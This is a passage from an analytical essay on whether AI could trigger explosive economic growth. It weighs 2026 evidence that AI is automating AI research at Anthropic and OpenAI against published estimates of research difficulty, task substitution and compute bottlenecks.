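Governments could also stop or delay an explosion by restricting large training runs or limiting the data developers may use. They could also create weak links by law, by requiring people to supervise AI in places such as hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are feasible for a while, because training needs so much hardware that it is hard to hide. But they think the rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so enforcement would need to cover ever smaller computers. Countries would also fear losing wealth and military power to rivals that did not hold back.

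They liken AI more to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, than to nuclear power, which regulation did restrict. They also cite England's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s onwards smugglers often got both out, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up.

England was trying to stop other countries from using machines that its own factories were free to use, so the example is weak evidence about governments that restrict a technology at home. Erdil and Besiroglu only argue that regulation is unlikely to hold growth down for several decades. They accept that it may delay AI's effects, and a ten-year delay would mean that an explosion isn't imminent.

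## Whether AI is taking over AI research

Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation begins with AI already doing all software research. Almeida and colleagues excluded AGI, so their model has no AI systems that do research. Both choices are assumptions, and we can't tell from either model which is closer to the truth. Better evidence came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI published figures on how much research its own systems do and Anthropic let an outside group inspect its internal records.

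### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The outside group was METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Over eleven weeks, they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and the use of AI.

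The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

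METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. But it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life" there.

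The public can debate the benchmark trend, but it can't check the 80% or the explanation for the trend, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's own account is slightly more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up progress, to roughly twice the earlier rate. In a securities filing early in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects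 from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Benchmarks also become less informative once models get nearly everything right, because further progress hardly shows in the score. An index can therefore hide an acceleration as easily as exaggerate one. METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that the abilities most useful for AI research have become harder to measure as they grow.

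### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI measures something closer to the "share of tasks" in growth models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the programming tasks for inference, the code that runs finished models.

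OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company collects such figures. An AI classifier reviews the sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, so the remaining tasks may be easier to check than research in general.

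The 46% also covers a narrower set of tasks than it appears to, because researchers choose what to hand over and presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Agents were by then doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what they produced. People still decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up.

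Usage is growing faster than success. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Because these figures measure cost, a fourfold rise in two months does not mean four times as much research. Experiments per researcher have also risen, but so has OpenAI's computing power, and the company expects overall progress to increase more slowly than such figures.

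### Choosing which experiment to run

Jones named choosing which hypothesis to test as a weak link in research that machines might leave to people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a large part of this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. An AI model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The study compared the model on each task with the best attempt among 24 recruited experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, getting equally far with less than half as much.

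This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model in December 2025 was at roughly a quarter of the human standard. The trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation. Still, by the end of the year machines had overtaken people at a judgement that people clearly made better at the start.

The result also matters for the growth models because a laboratory that chooses its experiments better gets more out of its existing chips. It does not cover the choice of the eight problems. Deciding which problems deserve a laboratory's effort is a different skill, part of the planning that OpenAI's researchers still mostly do themselves.

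### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Its "loss", or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

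This could be the beginning of an explosion, or it could have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, so that two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect almost at once. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. If it is right, most of the sevenfold figure reflects how slow the earlier period was.

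The measure also leaves out a lot. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes the same omission while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The sample of unseen code is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

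Capability indices show no matching break. In December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which prediction loss would not capture. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a research note. Until someone tests it, the sevenfold figure is weaker evidence about AI's effect on research than METR's work at Anthropic.

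### Mathematics and other fields

In early 2024, Almeida and colleagues wrote that AI had made no fundamental contribution to theory. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

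A person guided the search for that proof, but AI can also make fundamental discoveries without human input. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a result that overturned a central assumption of computer science, and an internal Anthropic model found the core algorithm on its own. The 2024 premise therefore no longer holds.

These successes come from a field where a computer can check the answer. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. A developer can therefore train a model on proofs without paying experts to grade them, and can let thousands of agents fail as long as one succeeds. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, mostly with a single prompt. That rate is excellent when a program can check the results, but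 otherwise somebody would have to find the 9% among thousands of plausible-looking papers.

Laboratory scientists check results by experiment, which takes materials and time. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did more than 400 years of full-time work, but that many agents can't make a cell culture grow faster. In scientific computing, The Decoder reports that AI agents rewrote a genetics program, cutting its run time from 1,610 seconds to 27. Across several such projects, however, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty results with full confidence.

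Engineering has similar delays, because a flaw in a bridge or a battery may take years to appear. Much service work has no agreed test. No program can grade how well a carer helped a patient with dementia through a confused night, to use one of Jones and Tonetti's examples. AI may still learn these jobs, but its success with proofs is only indirect evidence that it will.

AI research falls between mathematics and most other science in how easily it can be automated. A training run ends with a score that a computer can read, but the score may not measure what the researcher cares about, and large runs take months. The mathematical results are therefore stronger evidence that AI research can be automated than that biology or construction can.

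### How much of the research is automated

None of these measurements gives the automated share of research directly, but Cotra infers a range from the doubled pace of progress. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. Compute growth did not speed up, so the whole acceleration must come from software. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

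Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in research. Under that assumption, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Allowing for this and for the uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates that labour has increased about tenfold so far. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold increase.

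The next table applies the same method to METR's whole range. It counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI and leaves out the extra labour needed to keep up the pace. The last two columns use the earlier weak-links formula, which assumes that machines do their tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the remaining tasks.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace from AI's help alone | Increase in research labour | Tasks automated if σ = 0.5 | Tasks automated if σ = 0.2 |
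|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 2.2× | 32% | 47% |
| 2× | 1.8× | 6.8× | 62% | 78% |
| 3× | 2.6× | 17.6× | 76% | 90% |

The shares are rough because the formula counts only complete replacement, while AI also helps people with tasks it can't do alone. They suggest that AI does between a third and nine tenths of the work that research at Anthropic used to take. Even the top of that range is below the full automation that the six-year simulation starts with.

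OpenAI's figure fits the lower end. If AI did 46% of all research tasks, then by the same formulas researchers would be 2.2 to 3.4 times as productive and AI progress would be only 20–40% faster. The two companies may really differ, but the 46% leaves out tasks that an agent finished with some human help, and those save time too.

OpenAI's data are more striking as a measure of the automation rate, x. Between March and October, the share of these tasks that agents failed to finish alone fell from 77% to 54%. At that speed, agents would take over 46% of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's historical record and 4.2% in the computer industry. This comparison is tilted in AI's favor because the OpenAI data cover only seven months, one company and tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate. Even if the true rate for research were only a quarter as high,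 it would still be far outside the historical record that Jones and Tonetti use to set the rate in their main simulation.

### Self-sustaining feedback or a one-time gain

A doubled pace would not by itself show that AI research has become self-sustaining. A single boost to research effort also speeds up progress at first, but progress slows again as ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year until better tools suddenly made it grow 2.6 times as fast, the figure behind the middle row of the table. If research effort otherwise grows as before, the speed-up shrinks to 1.3 times within a year when β is 0.8, and to 1.8 times with the lower β of 0.32 from *GATE*.

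Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year with no obvious sign of fading. This is evidence against a one-time boost from better tools as the explanation, at least if β is near 0.8. Cotra concludes that AI's contribution must be rising. If the acceleration is also self-reinforcing, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that research at Anthropic is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

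But a faster pace can also persist for reasons that have little to do with AI's help, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but it rose by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, and its pace was roughly steady afterwards. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

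This explanation fits the public data well. It is also consistent with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, and with the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. It is harder to reconcile with METR's conclusion that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, but the evidence for that conclusion is mostly secret. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) offers a different reading of the same chart, in which scores jumped when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived and progress then continued 1.63 times as fast as before. That reading also fits the scores quite well, and it still includes some acceleration.

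In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) changed position strongly on whether AI will fully automate AI research sooner than people thought. Davidson treats whether progress will keep accelerating after that point, with a fixed supply of computing power, as a separate question. Davidson's position on that question changed only moderately, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way".

Davidson reaches this view by examining each step of the feedback loop. Better AI supplies more research labour, and recent experience suggests far more than Davidson had expected. The extra labour must then raise total research effort. It evidently did so without faster growth in computing power, although a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. Finally, more effort must produce better AI, and there is only slight evidence that it does so more readily than before. Davidson adds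 that an explanation like nostalgebraist's also implies stronger feedback, because if AI's help did not cause the faster progress, research itself must have become more productive. That holds only as long as the new methods keep producing gains, and a company may be able to introduce large-scale reinforcement learning only once.

Each round of improvement also takes time. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI's two recent pretraining advances came five to six months apart. If every round took three to six months, ten years would allow only 20 to 40 rounds. Ord argues that AI progress could still accelerate on such a schedule but could not reach a singularity unless the rounds became much shorter.

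If the pace kept rising while hiring and computing power grew only as fast as before, that would distinguish the two readings. A pace that doubled and then held steady would fit either. On the public evidence, AI already supplies much of the labour in AI research, but the case that the process sustains itself is weaker.

Well-informed people weigh this evidence very differently. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. That is a good reason to expect similar progress in AI research to the extent that AI research, like mathematics, has answers a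 computer can check. It is a weaker reason to expect it in every field.

Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a chance of about 20% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which puts the likely start of explosive growth just outside the ten-year window but leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date. The longer timeline doesn't come from doubts about growth theory, since Erdil and Besiroglu have argued that AI able to replace workers would probably bring explosive growth.

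### From faster AI to faster growth

Even if the pace of AI progress has permanently doubled, world output may not grow much faster. With σ at 1, AI adds to output growth roughly in proportion to the share of the economy's work it does. Suppose this share is 1% and the supply of computing power is fixed. If software efficiency triples each year, AI raises output by 1.1% a year. If the pace of improvement doubles, so that efficiency rises ninefold each year, AI raises output by 2.2% a year. If AI did 5% of the work, the same change would raise its contribution from 5.6% to 11.6% a year. Weak links would make all these numbers smaller.

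Faster research therefore matters for growth mostly by expanding the range of work AI can do. A better model may take over tasks its predecessor could not, which would raise the share of work that AI does. But the 2026 measurements come from software research at two companies that, unlike a hospital or a construction firm, build the tools, employ expert users and can see most results on a screen.

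The gap is a problem for both kinds of growth model. Jones and Tonetti assume that an AI laboratory is just as hard to automate as everything else, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it is far easier. Automation can therefore be slow on average but very fast in the sector that matters most for further progress in AI. The figures do not show automation spreading nearly as fast elsewhere, however, so AI could improve explosively for some years while GDP growth stayed close to normal.

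In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, an economic explosion requires automation both in software research and in the rest of the economy, where AI does 5% of the work. People now earn around $2.5 trillion a year for that 5%, based on Potlogea and Ho's figure for world labour income. If Patel is right about AI researchers, the software condition could be met by about 2028, and the date of an explosion would then depend on how long the rest of the economy takes to reach 5%.

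## How well the decisive parameters are known

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic indicate how much research AI does, but a forecast also depends on how much that research yields. In the growth models, the yield depends on research difficulty (β), how easily tasks can replace one another (σ), and the returns to software research. Economists have estimated all three, but the published values for each differ enough to change a model's conclusion.

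### Research difficulty

Most of the β values in these models go back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of highly educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Nobody can count ideas directly, so they define an idea as a given percentage improvement in whatever the field is trying to improve. Research productivity is then the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers.

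If research productivity falls as ideas accumulate, β is the rate at which it falls divided by the growth rate of ideas. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year while the productivity of chip research fell by 7% a year, so β is 0.2. For the American economy, TFP grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by about 5%, so β is more than 3. When progress is steady, this amounts to dividing the growth of research effort by the growth of ideas. The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gives these values, among others:

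| Field | Annual change in research productivity | Years for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Listed companies, by sales | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
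| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | Rising | −0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lower β because chip companies expanded their research very quickly and made a great deal of progress in return. The results also depend heavily on what counts as research. In the cotton rows, ideas get harder to find unless work on pesticides and herbicides is included, in which case they get easier to find.

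In the published version, the figure for the whole economy is 3.1, the value Almeida and colleagues use. Even a revision this small matters in a model close to its threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's March calibration, which has a β of 3, growth eventually reaches 19% a year. It would reach 11% with a β of 3.1 and 5% with a β of 3.4. The model takes centuries to reach any of these rates, so the revision affects growth in the long run but not in the next decade.

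None of the rows above gives the β of 0.4 that Almeida and colleagues use for AI. That value matches a second measure of the chip industry, which uses the industry's TFP instead of the number of transistors. On this measure, research productivity fell by 3.2% to 6.1% a year, depending on which companies and spending are counted (Bui 2025, lecture slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*). These declines imply a β of 0.4 if the industry's TFP grew by 8–15% a year.

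The difference between 0.2 and 0.4 comes partly from the units used to measure progress. The same engineers did the same work, but TFP grew more slowly than the transistor count, so each percentage point of progress appears to have taken more research when measured by TFP. In a model of AI research, the right unit depends on what better software does. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run, software resembles the transistor count, and 0.2 is the natural comparison.

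The Moore's law figure averages estimates that depend on doubtful choices about which research to count. Under a narrow definition of chip research, research productivity fell by 4.8% a year, which implies a β of 0.14. A broad definition gives 0.22, and counting only Intel's research gives 0.39. The blog Nintil suggests that Intel may have got worse at research, in which case the decline would reflect one company's problems more than the difficulty of the subject.

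These choices matter much more in one of the two main models than in the other. In the two-stock model by Almeida and colleagues, with λ set consistently to 1, growth explodes if AI's β is below 0.32, which is true of every figure except Intel's. In the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' model, the share of tasks AI must do for an explosion rises only from 10% with the narrow definition to 19% with Intel alone. A large error in β would not overturn that conclusion, because it also depends on software and on the feedback through output.

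### The returns to research effort

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work. In slides from March 2018, they argue that a different λ would only rescale the trend, that dividing spending by wages already allows for differences in talent, and that economists do not agree on the right value. Almeida and colleagues use two values, 0.8 in one calibration and 0.1 in the other.

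The first defence works for their purpose. With λ at 0.75, the productivity of American research falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, so the estimate of β shrinks along with λ and the ratio between them hardly changes. In many models, that ratio determines whether growth explodes, but not when. The best-known data on research difficulty therefore contain very little information about the timing of an explosion.

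### What falling research productivity measures

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the method behind the β of 3 does not measure ideas. If they are right, β does not describe how hard ideas are to find. The result for chips assumes that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the productivity of chip research would have risen 64,197-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life gained rather than percentage gains, so their definition of an idea differs between fields.

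The inconsistency is a good reason not to compare corn with cancer research, but it matters less for the growth models, which also define ideas as percentage improvements and so need a β measured that way. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. A more serious objection for the models is that a single technology can run into difficulties while new ones replace it. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist a century ago would have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. Answering that objection requires data on the whole economy, and those data rely on TFP, which the critics consider a terrible measure of innovation.

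Bloom and colleagues have a strong reply to doubts that β is positive. As Bui summarises it, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so another measure of progress would show constant research productivity only if its growth rate doubled just as often. No such acceleration has occurred. But this argument doesn't establish how large β is. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year after 1930, which, divided by TFP growth of 1.5%, gives a β of 2.9. If the statistics missed one percentage point of growth every year, β would be 1.7. Jones and Tonetti's past-pattern calibration would then be well past the threshold for an eventual explosion, provided nothing else in it changed.

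Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate turning research into ideas from turning ideas into growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. They linked American patents to census records from 1977 to 2021 covering all private firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% in the late 1970s and by 0.48% in the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The growth that firms had in common, regardless of what they invented, declined.

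How strongly the patent data contradict a β of 3.1 depends on what a patent represents. In the idea production function, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to the stock of ideas raised to the power 1 − β. If TFP grows by 1.5% a year for 40 years and β is 3.1, each researcher should be producing about 70% fewer new ideas by the end. The patent data show no such decline. They are compatible with a β between 0 and 1, however, because each researcher would then find more new ideas over time but add a smaller percentage to the stock. Patents also cover only some ideas, and the paper acknowledges that the unpatented ones could be both more important and harder to find.

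If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers would find ideas more easily than a β of 3 implies, but the ideas would add less to output. Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation, conclude that millions of AI geniuses might not automatically bring a productivity boom. They suspect that good ideas now spread more slowly between firms, that an ageing population has reduced the number of start-ups, and that large incumbents use political connections to hold off competitors. These problems don't necessarily get worse as ideas accumulate, so an estimate of β that includes their effects could be much too high in one decade and too low in another.

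Other studies put β close to zero or below it. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Ang and Madsen on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, which puts β at about 0.02. In that study, growth stayed steady despite more research because the number of products also grew, so research effort per product stayed about the same. Almeida and colleagues base the 0.2 in their second calibration on a meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira. Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, found that the most productive American firms have become better at research over time. Their estimates, as Almeida and colleagues quote them, imply a β between −0.02 and −0.24.

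With a negative β, growth accelerates even if the number of researchers stays fixed, though not necessarily quickly. Under the blow-up formula, growth that starts at 2% a year reaches a singularity after 208 years if β is −0.24 and after 2,500 years if β is −0.02. A low β matters much more once machines do the research. In Jones's formula, growth explodes when machines do a fifth of research tasks if β is 0.2, but never explodes if β is 3. Estimates for the same economy therefore support opposite conclusions about the long run, depending on whether the slowdown comes from exhausted ideas, a widening range of products or obstacles outside research. Jones lists the strength of increasing returns, which depends on λ/β, among the questions economists still have to answer.

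### Substitution between tasks

Jones and Tonetti apparently lowered their value for σ twice in the first half of 2026. No standard data set measures σ between tasks, so economists usually look at a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They estimate it from how far firms switch to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of capital.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. The average was 0.9, but after correcting for publication bias and weaknesses in method, they put the elasticity at 0.3. Publication bias raises the average because researchers tend to discard negative estimates, which make no sense in theory, but publish estimates that are equally far off in the other direction.

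The correction greatly changes the predicted effect of AI. Suppose machines did all cognitive work in unlimited quantity. By the formula for perfecting one part of the economy, output would rise 38-fold if σ is 0.9, the average from the literature, but only 19% if σ is 0.3, the corrected figure. A 19% rise is about six years of ordinary growth.

The measured elasticity of substitution between capital and labour also differs from the σ in the models, which is the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms use existing machines more and give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, but σ excludes the second, so σ should be lower. This supports Jones and Tonetti's choice of a low σ.

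A low elasticity estimated from past data is little guide to machines that can do whole jobs, because those data describe machines that took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. An accounting program needs an accountant, so more software cannot make up for a shortage of accountants. If an AI system can do everything the accountant does, a firm can replace one with the other however poorly the individual tasks substitute for each other. In a task model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, could stay at 0.3 without protecting the accountant's job, because no task remains that only a person can do. Past estimates can therefore inform forecasts about partial automation, but the step to full automation depends on what AI can do, which no elasticity measures.

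### The returns to software research

Once AI does all software research, progress accelerates if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1 and nothing else holds the research back. The best data for estimating this ratio come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve in public. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explains how his team used these data. Volunteers submit a test for each proposed change, in which the new version plays the old one many times. The team counted these tests as research effort and converted each gain in playing strength into the computing power it saved. Progress rose slightly less than in proportion to effort, which puts the returns just below 1.

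*GATE* takes a λ of 0.4 from the same chess research, but its returns are 1.25, just above 1. Its default λ is lower, at 0.14, because it describes the effect of money instead of researchers. The developers multiply 0.4 by 0.35, assuming that an extra dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of additional research labour. Doubling the budget then speeds up progress by 10%, whereas doubling the number of researchers would speed it up by 32%.

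Estimates for AI research itself are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with such values and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

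That date is less certain than the ratio used to calculate it. If software efficiency starts by tripling every year and β is 1, the blow-up formula gives a tenfold speed-up after 11 months with returns of 1.9, but after 4.1 years with returns of 1.2. A β of 0.32, as in GATE, would roughly triple both periods. On the lower estimates, an explosion in software could take most of the ten years that count here as imminent, even if AI automated all the research tomorrow.

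*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why the estimates differ so much. The returns are equal to the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and neither is well measured. One estimate is that better algorithms for pretraining tripled efficiency every year. Another puts the gain at only 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for models at the frontier. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Using staff as the measure of effort gives these returns:

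| Annual gain in software efficiency | If staff doubles each year | If staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The estimates in the table fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. The staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, and the companies do not publish how many researchers they employ. If the number of researchers grew more slowly than total staff, the true returns would be higher.

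Estimated returns to research effort are lower when effort includes computing power, because an estimate based on staff alone credits researchers with progress that came partly from more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures effort as an average of researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. If staff doubles each year, computing power for research quadruples, software efficiency triples and a third of the spending goes on staff, then effort grows 3.2-fold a year and the estimated returns are 0.95, compared with 1.6 when only staff is counted.

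### Whether scarce computing power limits AI researchers

AIs that do research need chips both to run and to do experiments. If ideas are useless until they are tested in a large experiment, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means when AI can do all the research and the supply of chips is fixed.

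If computing power and research labour replace each other easily, with σ above 1, software explodes under the usual condition that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, computing power limits research however many AI researchers there are, so software explodes only if β is negative. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed β. The returns, λ/β, must then be above 3 if that share is one third, or above 2 if it is one half. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate is 1.9, which is below both thresholds. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a σ of 1 between scientists and computing power, which is already a substantial degree of substitution.

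Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means that they substituted chips for people, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so a test at realistic scale needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the price of each experiment rises relative to pay, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

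The two results come from the same 27 observations but support opposite conclusions about a software explosion, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also estimated many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

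Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve these extrapolations.

The acceleration at Anthropic gives a rough test of σ that Whitfill and Wu did not have. If AI's help makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, as in the middle estimate based on METR's work, research effort must have risen at least 2.6-fold without faster growth in computing power. By the weak-links formula, if σ is 0.3 and labour's share of research is a half, even unlimited labour would raise effort by only 35%. A 2.6-fold rise requires a σ of at least 0.58 with that share, or at least 0.70 with a share of a third.

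This is evidence against an extremely tight bottleneck, but only if AI's help caused the faster progress, which nostalgebraist disputes, and if Anthropic did not shift a larger share of its computing power to experiments. It does not show that σ is above 1, because the evidence so far would look the same if research were going to double or triple in speed and then stall for lack of chips.

### When AI changes the parameters

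Nearly all these estimates describe periods when people did the research. Whitfill and Wu assume this for the years before 2025, and it is even clearer for chip design in the 1970s and corn breeding in the 1980s. AI could change each parameter, and not always in the direction that speeds up growth.

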